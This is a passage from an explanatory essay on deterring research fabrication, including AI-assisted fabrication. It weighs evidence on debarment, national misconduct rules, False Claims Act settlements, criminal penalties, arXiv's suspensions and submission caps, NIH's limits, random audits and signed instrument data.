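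Telling prospective employers about misconduct doesn't always prevent reoffending either. The University of Illinois found another researcher guilty of some charges, and a dean read an agreed warning to two prospective employers. One hired the researcher with tenure anyway, without asking for the full report, and later dismissed the researcher for the same behaviour. Undark chose these cases because the researchers had reoffended, so they can't be used to estimate a reoffending rate.

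To measure the rate of reoffending and see whether debarment lowers it, someone would have to compare debarred researchers with similar researchers who were not debarred. The two groups tend to differ in the kind of misconduct involved. Armond and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fabrication and falsification cases were 8.8 times as likely as other misconduct cases to end in exclusion from funding. If debarred researchers reoffended more often, they might have been more dishonest to begin with. The same problem would affect a study of companies barred from public contracts or doctors disqualified from running drug trials.

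No study seems to have isolated the deterrent effect of research debarment. Randomly assigning offenders to debarment or supervision would remove selection bias, but there are too few offenders for such a trial. If 5% of supervised researchers reoffended and debarment halved that rate, a trial would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ORI's usual ten findings a year, recruiting them would take about 180 years.

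### Countries with enforceable rules

General deterrence is easier to study, because it should affect every researcher in a country and not just the few who are caught. Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct*, looked for it in duplicated images. Three of them had already inspected 8,138 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2013 and 2014 by eye and found problematic duplications in 346. In 83 of these, the same image appeared twice unchanged, which could easily be a labelling mistake. In the other 263, someone had shifted, rotated, reversed or altered the image.

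Fanelli and colleagues concentrated on the 263 papers that probably include many deliberate fakes. They matched each paper with two clean ones, published just before and just after it, and tested which features of the authors and their countries were associated with manipulation. They registered their analysis plan in advance. Because the papers came from a systematic search, the results don't depend on how readily people complain or journals act, which is a big advantage over retraction studies.

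Authors in countries with national, legally enforceable misconduct rules (the US, Denmark and Norway) were significantly less likely to have published a manipulated duplicate. The risk was no lower, and if anything higher, where national rules lacked legal force or rules were left to individual institutions.

This evidence for penalties looks weaker when one compares individual countries. The odds ratios below compare each country's odds of a manipulated duplicate with those of the US.

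| Country | Misconduct rules | Publication incentive | Academic culture | Odds compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | National, enforceable | Career | Anglo-American | 1 |
| China | National, not enforceable | Cash | State-led development, German model | 3.03 (first authors), 4.62 (last authors) |
| Japan | National, not enforceable | Not classified | State-led development, German model | Significantly lower |
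| Germany | National, not enforceable | Career | Intermediate | Lower, but not significantly |
| India | Institutional | Not classified | Not classified | 4.83 (first authors), 5.31 (last authors) |

If 1% of papers by US first authors contained such images, these ratios would imply about 3.0% for Chinese first authors and 4.7% for Indian ones.

China and Japan had the same kinds of misconduct rules and academic culture but opposite results. Germany and Australia, which had no legally enforceable national rules, tended to do slightly better than the US. So the apparent benefit of enforceable rules may mostly reflect the gap between the US and a few large countries such as China and India, which differ from the US in many other ways. Fanelli and colleagues accept that they can't show causation, and suggest that countries with national policies may have higher standards of research.

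The study only partly supports the idea that pressure to publish causes misconduct. The risk was higher in countries that paid researchers cash for papers (China, South Korea and Turkey). It was no higher, and sometimes lower, in countries that tied careers or university funding to publications. China and South Korea also count as having unenforceable rules and a German academic model, so they supply much of the evidence for three different explanations.

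The evidence on social control, meaning scrutiny by colleagues, depends less on how one classifies countries. For a given distance between co-authors, larger teams had a lower risk, which fits the idea that people are less inclined to fake data when colleagues nearby might notice.

Counting duplicated images misses invented spreadsheets and images generated from scratch. A fabricator who fears punishment can either stop or hide the fakes better, and duplicates would fall in both cases. A repeat of this study today might therefore suggest that a country's penalties had reduced fabrication when it had not fallen.

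### Before and after China's reforms

Comparing one country before and after a reform avoids some of these problems. In late February 2020, China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and to stop hiring or promoting people based solely on how many papers they had published (Nature Index, *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020). The ban lowers b, the gain from a fake in the deterrence inequality, rather than raising the penalty.

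The reform may have changed little in practice. Shu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, reported that it had not changed researchers' publication practices, and Times Higher Education ran the headline *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'*. If institutions kept rewarding the same things, we can't learn much about incentives from the reform.

China's retraction rate rose steeply after the ban on bonuses, from an average of 0.10% in 2012–2019 to 0.53% in 2023, according to *Mapping retracted articles and exploring regional differences in China, 2012–2023*. Removing the bonuses probably didn't cause the rise. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a report that about 8,200 of 9,600 retracted Hindawi articles had at least one co-author with a Chinese affiliation, and mass retractions on that scale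 would hide any effect of the ban.

The same article cites a survey, published in 2024, of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in southwest China. Of the respondents, 49.0% admitted to falsifying data, materials, literature or annotations, or to fabricating results. The figure is alarming, even though the question covered much more than invented data. Without a similar survey from before 2020, the figure doesn't show whether the ban helped.

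Yao, Zhang and Tian (2024), in *Evaluation of research integrity policy*, used retraction counts from 31 Chinese provinces between 2013 and 2022 to estimate the effect of research integrity policies. Their statistical model allowed national trends to affect some provinces more than others. The policies raised the number of retractions by about 10.8. The increase was about 15.2 in central and western provinces, and was not statistically significant in the east and northeast.

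Yao and colleagues treat this increase as a sign that the policies work. They may well be right that enforcement improved, but the increase isn't evidence of deterrence. Because journals often take years to retract a paper, many of the authors affected soon after a policy began had published before it existed, so it could not have deterred them.

China later linked retractions to penalties more closely. UKSG's *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* describes an order under which researchers must declare their retracted papers, universities must investigate misconduct, and anyone who hides a retraction faces punishment. The order should raise s, the chance that a detected fake leads to a penalty.

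A funder could test whether a heavier penalty deters fabrication by doubling the usual ban in half of its grant programmes, chosen at random, and telling every grantee which rule applied to them. A few years later it would audit the raw data behind a random sample of papers from both halves, excluding papers by anyone already debarred so that the effect of removing offenders was not mistaken for deterrence. If 3.0% of papers failed the audit under the longer ban and 3.8% under the usual one, the longer ban would have prevented about a fifth of the failures. But reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 8,000 audits in each half, which few funders would pay for.

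### When the university pays

Repayment usually falls on the institution that received the grant. William Armstead, a scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, claimed to have tested drugs for brain injury on newborn pigs. Avril (2024), in *New documents show how Penn investigated a scientist*, reports that federal officials found 51 falsified or fabricated images, charts and other items in his studies and grant applications. Penn received the complaint in February 2019 and accepted its committee's findings in January 2022. Two months later it repaid NIH nearly $1.7 million, the total Armstead had received over five years. In July 2023 ORI announced that Armstead, then 65 or 66, had agreed to a seven-year ban.

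The repayment came well before the ban, but Penn paid it. A researcher deciding whether to reuse an old image has little reason to fear a bill his employer will pay. Repayment is more likely to influence the university, which can decide how carefully to check its researchers' data.

The threat of repayment could also persuade a university not to look for misconduct. Eugenie Reich, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told Avril that the government could legally have sought nearly $4.2 million, three times the $1.4 million Armstead received during the four years with falsified progress reports. Investigations also cost money. Stern and colleagues cite one at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute that cost more than $500,000, compared with the average of about $393,000 that NIH spent on each paper they studied.

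Suppose a university with a case like Armstead's can investigate and repay for $2.2 million, or keep quiet and pay $4.7 million if an outsider exposes the fraud. Keeping quiet costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 47%. The real threshold is probably lower, because this calculation leaves out damage to the university's reputation and the consequences of ignoring federal rules. But if outsiders rarely expose fraud, the discount for coming forward has to be large.

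The government offers such discounts, and some institutions report themselves. Northwestern University paid $2,303,749 after disclosing a former researcher's alleged falsification, according to the health department inspector general's notice *Northwestern University Agreed to Pay $2.3 Million*. Feldesman's *The Intersection of Research Misconduct and the False Claims Act* describes a case in which Purdue University paid $737,391 in restitution and the researcher was excluded for ten years.

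The inspector general can also fine individuals. HHS-OIG's *Dr. Timothy Niewold Agreed to Pay $160,000* describes alleged false statements in four NIH applications, three of which were never funded. In those three, Niewold allegedly claimed that a research centre had promised him more than 1,600 blood samples. Fining the individual seems a better deterrent than charging the employer, and it can penalise someone who gained nothing from the lie.

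### Paying people to find fraud

Much larger payments come from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Government Executive's *Duke University Pays $112 Million to Settle Federal Grant Fraud Case* (2019) reports that Duke settled claims over falsified mouse lung research that had supported 30 grants. The whistleblower received $33.75 million.

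Sholto David, who looks for faked images in published papers, brought a more recent case against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, which ended in a $15 million settlement in December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images, and that a supervising researcher had not overseen them sufficiently. Another researcher had won four grants after citing a paper without disclosing the problems with its images. The settlement did not determine liability.

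Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) quotes Renée Brooker, a whistleblower lawyer, as saying that the government needs to make an example of such cases to deter other institutions. Whistleblower lawyers have a financial interest in saying so, and nobody has measured whether other institutions changed their behaviour. The settlement also refers to the two senior scientists only as "Researcher 1" and "Researcher 2", which limits its value as a warning to individuals.

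These lawsuits may deter more by rewarding detection than by punishing institutions. David received $2.625 million, and in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, such rewards for checking reduce faking. The case took 20 months, whereas Eva Gunasekera, another whistleblower lawyer, says such cases usually take at least three years.

The reward may not last, though. Defendants are arguing that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring these suits, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). Most district courts have rejected the argument, but a federal judge in Florida accepted it, and three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question.

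AI-generated images would make cases like David's harder to build. Reich, who represented him, said that most of the evidence was public, since anyone could compare the duplicated images. A generated blot has no published duplicate to compare it with, so the whistleblower would more likely be someone inside the laboratory who knew that nobody had run the experiment. The Duke whistleblower was a former lab technician. Brooker doubts that many people who work on federal grants know about the rewards, and telling them might do more against AI-assisted fabrication than larger settlements would.

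### The case for prison

Tang's *Context-Dependent Criminalization of Acts of Research Misconduct* lists several prominent cases of researchers who went to prison. Eric Poehlman, who studied ageing and obesity, falsified 17 NIH grant applications and received a sentence of a year and a day and a lifetime ban from federal grants. Dong-Pyou Han fabricated HIV vaccine results and received 57 months in prison. In Britain, Steven Eaton went to jail for faking data on experimental cancer drugs.

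The best argument for criminal penalties concerns junior researchers. Bülow and Helgesson's *Criminalization of scientific misconduct* attributes it to Barbara Redman and Arthur Caplan, who point out that a junior researcher who fails to publish in good journals may lose funding and career prospects anyway. If the worst penalty for fraud is no worse than that, it can't deter much. A postdoc who will have to leave academia without another paper may have almost nothing more to lose by fabricating one than by staying honest. The threat of prison would give them more to lose, since people can lose their freedom whether or not they have a career.

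The argument shows that some people need to face a penalty other than dismissal, but it doesn't have to be prison. A fine like Niewold's would also deter someone with no academic future, and it requires less proof than a prison sentence.

Prosecutions are also so rare that they can hardly affect anyone's decision to fabricate. Suppose prison is ten times as bad as losing a career, which makes it a loss of 1,000 on the scale of the earlier example, and that one fabricator in 1,000 is imprisoned. The threat of prison then adds 1 to the expected penalty, while the net gain from an AI-made paper is 9.5. Criminal law might still deter people who greatly overestimate the risk.

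A major obstacle to more prosecutions is that a criminal court needs much stronger evidence of both the act and the intent than a misconduct committee does. Tang notes that prosecutors therefore often charge researchers with something only indirectly related to the fabrication. South Korean prosecutors charged the stem-cell researcher Woo-Suk Hwang with fraud, embezzlement and breaking the bioethics law. Other prosecutions concern stolen money and involve no fake data. Law360's *Danish Researcher Pleads Guilty to Stealing CDC Grant Money* describes a researcher who diverted more than $1 million in grant funds.

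For AI-assisted fabrication, a false statement in a grant application is probably the easiest charge to bring, because it doesn't matter whether the data were faked by hand or with AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew the data were fake. Submitting unchecked AI output would rarely meet that standard, and it should not be treated as if it did.

According to Tang, Bülow and Helgesson argue that a law against fabrication, falsification and plagiarism would cover many minor acts and miss some dangerous ones. Tang proposes that academic investigators establish what happened and pass a case to prosecutors if the intent, risk and harm are serious enough and the act breaks an existing law. Someone who falsifies data on a gene in fruit flies would face academic penalties, while someone who falsifies data on the same gene in a cancer trial could face prosecution. This is fairer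 than treating them alike, but it is less useful as a deterrent because researchers can't easily predict which cases investigators will pass on.

Opponents also worry about the effect on honest people. Scott Burris, whom Tang quotes, warned of a "chilling effect" in which researchers avoid controversial subjects for fear that a mistake could send them to jail. Most of the fellows in Roy and Edwards' survey already would not commit to reporting a suspect, and more might hesitate if a report could send a labmate to prison. Benjamin Sovacool argues instead that stricter laws, combined with better protection, would encourage whistleblowers. Neither side offers much evidence, but if reporting did fall, the loss in detection could easily outweigh the added deterrence from heavier sentences.

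Most of these objections are weaker for paper mills, although nobody on Tang's list ran one. A business that sells invented data to hundreds of customers clearly intends to deceive, and prosecuting its owners would not discourage honest scientists from studying difficult subjects. Fines and prison are also among the few penalties that could affect owners who have no academic careers.

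## Bans and submission limits introduced in response to AI

Since 2025, arXiv and NIH have introduced AI rules that they can apply without a misconduct finding. A preprint server can refuse a researcher's next paper without proving, as a prosecutor must, that the researcher meant to deceive. Some of the rules penalise people who submit unchecked AI output, and others limit how much anyone can submit, honest or not.

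### arXiv's one-year suspension

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors will lose access to arXiv for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model produced. Authors may still use AI. His examples of such evidence, listed in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), include hallucinated references and comments left by the chatbot, such as an instruction to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers.

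arXiv had punished breaches of its code of conduct before, but Dietterich told Nature that it had no standardised sanctions. Under the new rule, a moderator finds the evidence, a section chair confirms it and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web.

The rules after the one-year suspension are less clear. Dietterich wrote that arXiv will take an author's later papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026). He said authors can ask for reinstatement, only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. For someone in a fast-moving field, a permanent peer-review condition could easily be worse than the suspension, so arXiv should make clear which version applies.

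Peer review is also a weak check on references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 preprints with untraceable references from the biology server bioRxiv into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible for a paper. The Norwegian professor who escaped a misconduct finding over a doctoral candidate's false references could therefore have lost access to arXiv along with the candidate. This gives co-authors a reason to check each other's work, which most misconduct rules do not.

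Under the rule, co-authors share responsibility only if they agreed to be listed. If someone adds a name without permission, arXiv would generally report them to their institution. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to identify and punish that person. arXiv then inspects the person's later submissions closely and may also suspend the person. Sigurðsson said that arXiv had already seen several unauthorised submissions of this kind, including some from people with no connection to the collaboration they named.

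### How it compares with a federal case

| | arXiv suspension | ORI finding |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence must show | The authors did not check AI output | Intentional, knowing or reckless fabrication, falsification or plagiarism |
| Standard of proof | "Incontrovertible" | More likely than not |
| Time from submission to penalty | Possibly weeks | More than five years in Andrade's case |
| People covered | Anyone who submits to arXiv | Researchers with Public Health Service support |
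| Usual penalty | One year's suspension, sometimes followed by a peer-review condition | Three years of supervision or exclusion from funding |

arXiv's standard of proof sounds much stricter than ORI's, but arXiv has much less to prove. A chatbot's leftover comment shows that nobody read the text properly, and arXiv doesn't need to know what the author was thinking. A non-existent reference is slightly weaker evidence, since it shows that nobody looked the work up but not that AI invented it.

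The time in the table is an estimate, because arXiv doesn't publish how long suspensions take. In October 2026 its moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day, with nearly 4,000 waiting, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), so they could spot an obvious offence within days. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a penalty imposed after a month keeps about 99% of its weight, compared with 62% after five years.

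ORI's penalties and arXiv's one-year ban mostly affect different people, because ORI deals with biomedical research while arXiv mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. A postdoc who fabricated a blot could probably do without arXiv for a year. A machine learning researcher would find that much harder, because an arXiv paper can bring status in that field before any journal or conference has accepted it.

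### Can arXiv enforce it?

Reese Richardson, who led the study of organised fraud discussed earlier, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule on a large scale. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references probably reach arXiv every year. Pursuing them all would require staff to judge each case and answer the appeals, while pursuing only a few would give authors little reason to start checking their references.

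The effort needed to confirm suspected hallucinations supports his point. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated after a deliberately cautious manual check. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv received about 3,353 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone. If arXiv's software were no more precise, someone would have to check about 50,000 references a month to confirm that many. arXiv could check fewer, since one confirmed hallucinated reference is enough to suspend an author.

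The risk of suspension may also be too small to change behaviour. In the earlier example of a careless author, the effort of checking references counted as a loss of 0.1. Suppose a year without arXiv is a loss of 5, and one in 50 papers with a hallucinated reference leads to a suspension. An author who thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot invented a reference expects to lose only 0.01 by not checking. That author would have reason to check only if about one in five papers with a hallucinated reference led to a suspension.

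arXiv relies on a detection algorithm to find suspect papers before release, and on readers to report the ones it misses. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there is no shortage of possible tools. The difficulty is testing them and putting them into use before they go out of date, because AI changes and users react to what arXiv does. Dietterich has said that arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models but is far from deploying them.

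Richardson's objection seems strongest for references. Leftover chatbot comments are much easier to police, because a simple text search can find many of them and a moderator can confirm one in seconds.

Another objection is that suspended authors will publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied in Nature that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their work, and that platforms need to cooperate. He is right that arXiv doesn't have to host it, but a penalty deters less when authors can avoid it by switching servers.

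### Who gets caught

Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the rule because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills and not at legitimate authors. But it is likely to catch many ordinary authors too, because Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers. Between 2020 and August 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references were untraceable rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to 10% were untraceable rose by 3.6 points. The pattern is similar in biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references across the 2,810 affected papers mentioned earlier, or about 1.4 each.

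Many of these authors are newcomers. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than senior authors on similar papers without them, and about a third had published none. Newcomers are probably also the least likely to have heard of the rule.

A careful fabricator runs little risk of suspension. The Next Web points out that the rule won't catch people who use AI to invent data or to write fluent papers with no scientific content. According to the research institute Data & Society, arXiv's moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, and such papers can be impossible to spot without closer reading. A fall in false references, like a fall in duplicated images, would not prove that fabrication had fallen, because a fabricator can replace a false reference with a real one and keep the invented data.

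### No figures for before and after

arXiv doesn't seem to have published a count of suspensions. 澎湃新闻, summarising an article in *Nature*, reports that arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, but gives no number.

Zhao and colleagues provide a good baseline for measuring the rule's effect on papers. They compared the share of untraceable references with the share before chatbots, and treated the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on the social science server SSRN. They also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got past its moderators. These figures come from well before the rule, and no comparable ones cover the months since.

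Comparing arXiv before and after May 2026 could mislead, because software is improving too. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI tools designed for academic searches and found that such tools almost never invent sources. If authors switch to them, hallucinated references will fall even if no one fears a suspension. A fairer test would compare the change on arXiv with that on a server that has no such penalty.

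### Conferences that let the paper stand

Conferences have more chances than arXiv to catch false references, because reviewers read each paper before the conference accepts it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that, at computational linguistics conferences, suspect papers made up a larger share of submissions than of accepted papers, so reviewers presumably filtered some out. The comparison is rough because authors had made only about 20% of submissions public.

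Some hallucinated references still get published. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 were in seven publications, including four full papers.

Some machine learning researchers think that a hallucinated reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, replies that saying so signals tolerance and tempts authors to keep taking chances. Both can be right. An experiment may be sound even if a reference in the introduction is false. But if the conference does nothing about it, the author keeps the full benefit of the publication and has less reason to check references next time.

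### Two papers a month

arXiv has also restricted submissions without accusing anyone of anything. In autumn 2025 it began requiring peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, which moderators had previously accepted at their discretion, according to The Decoder. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the reasoning behind this. AI-generated text was more common in review papers, but there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds. These estimates depend on imperfect detectors, but a gap that large suggests that the restriction missed most of the problem. It could also cut submissions on computers and society by half.

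arXiv then made it harder for newcomers to submit. An institutional email address used to be enough in most fields. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) describes how arXiv began to require a previous paper in the field as well, or a personal endorsement from an established author. The change came to mathematics in December 2025 and to all other subjects in January 2026.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out a reasonable pace for authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a fairly small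 share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

According to the technology writer 闻乐 (2026), arXiv's limit covers all subjects combined. Rejected papers count towards it, but papers that the author withdraws before arXiv announces them do not. A paper counts only against the submitter's two slots, so co-authors keep theirs.

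The cap counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so it is easy to avoid. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit, and a group of five could submit ten papers a month by taking turns. Counting each paper against every author would prevent this, but a student could then be unable to submit because a supervisor on the paper had already reached the limit.

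The cap also would not stop a patient fabricator working alone. In the earlier example, an author needed four AI-made fakes for the benefits to outweigh the risk of punishment, which would take two months under the cap.

The cap gives authors a reason to be selective if they have good papers to submit. Someone with two good papers ready uses up a slot by submitting a poor one first, even if arXiv rejects it. Someone whose papers are all fake has no such reason, because they have nothing better to use the slot for.

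arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September. The cap did not reduce the total, but it may have slowed the growth, since monthly submissions had risen from about 30,000 in July to 40,000 in September. One month is too short to tell. If the volume doesn't fall, moderators will have no more time for each paper and are unlikely to have a better chance of detecting a fake.

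The limit also affects honest authors, and Sigurðsson accepts that it has delayed good papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time, rather than the amount of science being done, now determines how much enters the record each month. The objection is fair in principle, especially if AI lets good researchers work much faster. But for now, few people can produce more than 24 sound papers a year without a co-author who could submit some of them.

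### Six grant applications a year

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has limited each investigator to six applications a year, not counting those for training and conference grants. In the same notice, NIH (2025) states that it will not consider applications to be the applicant's original ideas if they are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are.

NIH's limit of six applications a year affects few people. According to the agency's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. The limit might stop someone from flooding the agency with chatbot proposals, but it will hardly affect a researcher who wants to put one invented figure into one application.

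The restriction on AI could affect many more applicants, but it is vague. NIH allows limited use of AI to reduce paperwork, and the notice doesn't define "substantially" or explain how the agency will detect a breach. Some universities have added their own checks. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section. Signing this falsely means lying to an employer, which may deter some researchers who would otherwise see undisclosed AI use as minor.

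NIH's restriction on AI-written applications adds little deterrence against fabrication because it concerns who wrote the application, not whether its data are real. A researcher who wrote every word of an application but included a fabricated blot would comply with the restriction, while still breaking the existing misconduct rules. NIH could also turn away an honest researcher who let a chatbot draft the background section.

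## What enforcement would need to change

To deter a fabricator whom submission limits barely affect, a reform has to change at least one term in the inequality b − k > p·s·d·L + m.

| Proposal | Terms it mainly changes | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of raw data | p, the chance of detection | Auditors' time, and resentment among honest researchers |
| Compulsory provenance records | k, the cost of faking, and p | Storage, new equipment and confidentiality |
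| Preservation of AI logs | s, the chance of a penalty after detection | Privacy |
| Deadlines and more staff | d, the discount for delay, and s | Salaries, and the risk of hasty decisions |
| Independent investigators | s | A new body to pay for, and universities' loss of control |
| Registers of findings | L, the loss if penalised | Privacy law, and penalties that never end |
| Whistleblower protection | p | Support for people who report, and malicious complaints |
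| Penalties graded by intent | L | Fabricators who pretend to be careless |

Nobody seems to have measured AI-assisted fabrication before and after any of these reforms, so the argument for each relies partly on arithmetic and on evidence from other kinds of misconduct.

### Random audits

Most misconduct cases begin with a complaint, but a random audit can reach a fabricator whom nobody suspects. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) simulated 100 laboratories competing to publish. The labs with the most papers were the most likely to produce new labs that copied their habits, so corner-cutting spread. Without audits, 99.8% of the simulations ended with false findings at their maximum rate. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations.

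This is weaker evidence for deterrence than it looks, because the simulation assumes that audited labs and their close contacts work more carefully afterwards. When Barnett and colleagues removed that assumption, auditing 1.35% of papers prevented the decline in 0.4% of simulations, compared with 71% with it. They also assumed that auditors could see exactly how many of a lab's findings were false, and they did not intend the audits to catch fraud.

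Audits are common in drug trials. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators* (2014) reviewed 9,481 inspections between 1977 and 2009, 88% of which were checks of data rather than responses to a specific concern. It found that 27% of the inspections cited inadequate or inaccurate records, but only 3.9% led to official FDA action. Auditors of university laboratories should likewise expect to find far more bad record-keeping than fraud.

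The FDA's experience also shows how an audit scheme can weaken. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports that the agency's inspections of clinical research peaked in 2017 and then declined, which officials blamed on the pandemic and a shortage of investigators. Government Executive (2024) reports that when inspectors recommended a finding of serious deficiencies, the agency typically downgraded it. Audits raise the chance of detection (p), but they deter little if officials then reduce the sanction (s).

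University scientists can accept audits under the right conditions. In *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, Kurreck, Castaños-Vélez and colleagues (2020) tried several kinds of audit in a Berlin neuroscience department with 12 research groups and about 100 people. They presented the audits as a chance to improve and made participation voluntary. They judged several formats workable, though audits took a lot of time and could feel like an inquisition. A compulsory scheme that could end careers would surely meet more resistance.

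### An illustrative audit scheme

Suppose a funder audits a random 3% of papers each year. A researcher who publishes four papers a year publishes 20 in five years. The chance that none is audited is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so the researcher has about a 46% chance of at least one audit.

That is the chance that auditors pick at least one of the 20 papers. If only one is fake, the chance that they pick it is still 3%, and they then have to recognise it as fake.

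The last column below shows a stricter scheme, in which auditors who select one of a researcher's papers check everything that researcher published in the previous five years.

| Share of fakes that auditors recognise | Chance of catching a single fake | Chance of catching at least one of 20 fakes | Chance of catching a single fake under the stricter scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 42% | 41% |
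| 50% | 1.5% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 11% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the earlier example, deterring one AI-made fake required about a 15.3% chance that it would be detected and punished. The basic scheme can't reach that for a single fake, however good the auditors are. If half of the recognised fakes led to a penalty, the stricter scheme would reach about 21% with auditors who recognise 90% of fakes, but only 11% with auditors who recognise half.

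An auditor who inspects a fabricated raw data file and finds nothing wrong makes matters worse, because the fabricator can then cite the successful audit. The Berlin department's outside certifiers, who had no training in preclinical research, missed problems specific to it.

Cost depends mostly on how long each audit takes. Barnett and colleagues estimated that auditing 1.94% of NIH-funded papers would cost $15.9 million a year, or about $8,700 per audited paper. At that price, auditing 3% would cost about $25 million. Their estimate may be much too high, since they also assume that one auditor could cover ten papers a month, or about $875 a paper. But the estimate leaves out the cost of setting up and governing the scheme. The stricter scheme could cost up to 20 times as much as the basic one because it covers up to 20 times as many papers.

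### Making a raw file hard to fake

Statistical checks can expose some invented data. For Better Science (2025) describes a 2025 meeting on research integrity where Nick Brown demonstrated GRIM, a test for impossible averages. If 25 people each give a whole-number score, for example, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Brown and other experts there insisted that lifelike random numbers are hard to fake, but a fabricator can always pass GRIM by having software generate 25 such scores and average them.

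AI can now fabricate raw instrument data too. Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, used ChatGPT to invent measurements from a quantum computing device, complete with noise and sudden jumps. They also had ChatGPT add a signal that would suggest a major discovery to real data from a nanowire, which changed only a strip a few pixels wide. Given real recordings from a common laboratory amplifier, ChatGPT produced new noise with the same frequency spectrum.

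ChatGPT struggled to keep a long series of measurements consistent. A real study can leave thousands of files with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings that all have to agree. Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend that researchers share all of their primary data, not just the files behind the published figures. This is good advice, but a full set of primary data may not stay hard to fake. Frolov and Kravchenko used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.4, and newer models are better at long tasks. ChatGPT also made the data by writing programs, and a program can produce a thousand files as easily as one, although keeping them consistent is harder.

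Instruments could also sign the files they produce. When a microscope saves an image, it could calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a secret key that the researcher doesn't have. An auditor could then check that the image came from that microscope and that nobody had edited it since. A postdoc who generated a blot with AI would have no signed file to deposit.

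The instrument itself has to sign the measurements, because software could alter them before they reach a signing program on the researcher's computer. Even then, a signature can't show what was in the sample tube. Signed files would probably have exposed Daniel Andrade's spliced blots, but his relabelled measurements would have carried a valid signature. Auditors would also need sample records, preferably kept by someone other than the researcher.

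*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) notes that forging a signed record is computationally infeasible, but that someone can still strip or replace the record. A deposit rule would therefore have to require an explanation for every missing signature. Many honest researchers would have such an explanation, since older instruments can't sign data.

Computational research could adopt something similar sooner. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) introduces K-Veritas, a program that monitors an experiment as it runs on the author's computer. It records the code, printed results and hardware activity, then sends a fingerprint of the record to an outside service for signing. If the author later changes an accuracy score in the paper from 84% to 91%, the paper no longer matches the signed record.

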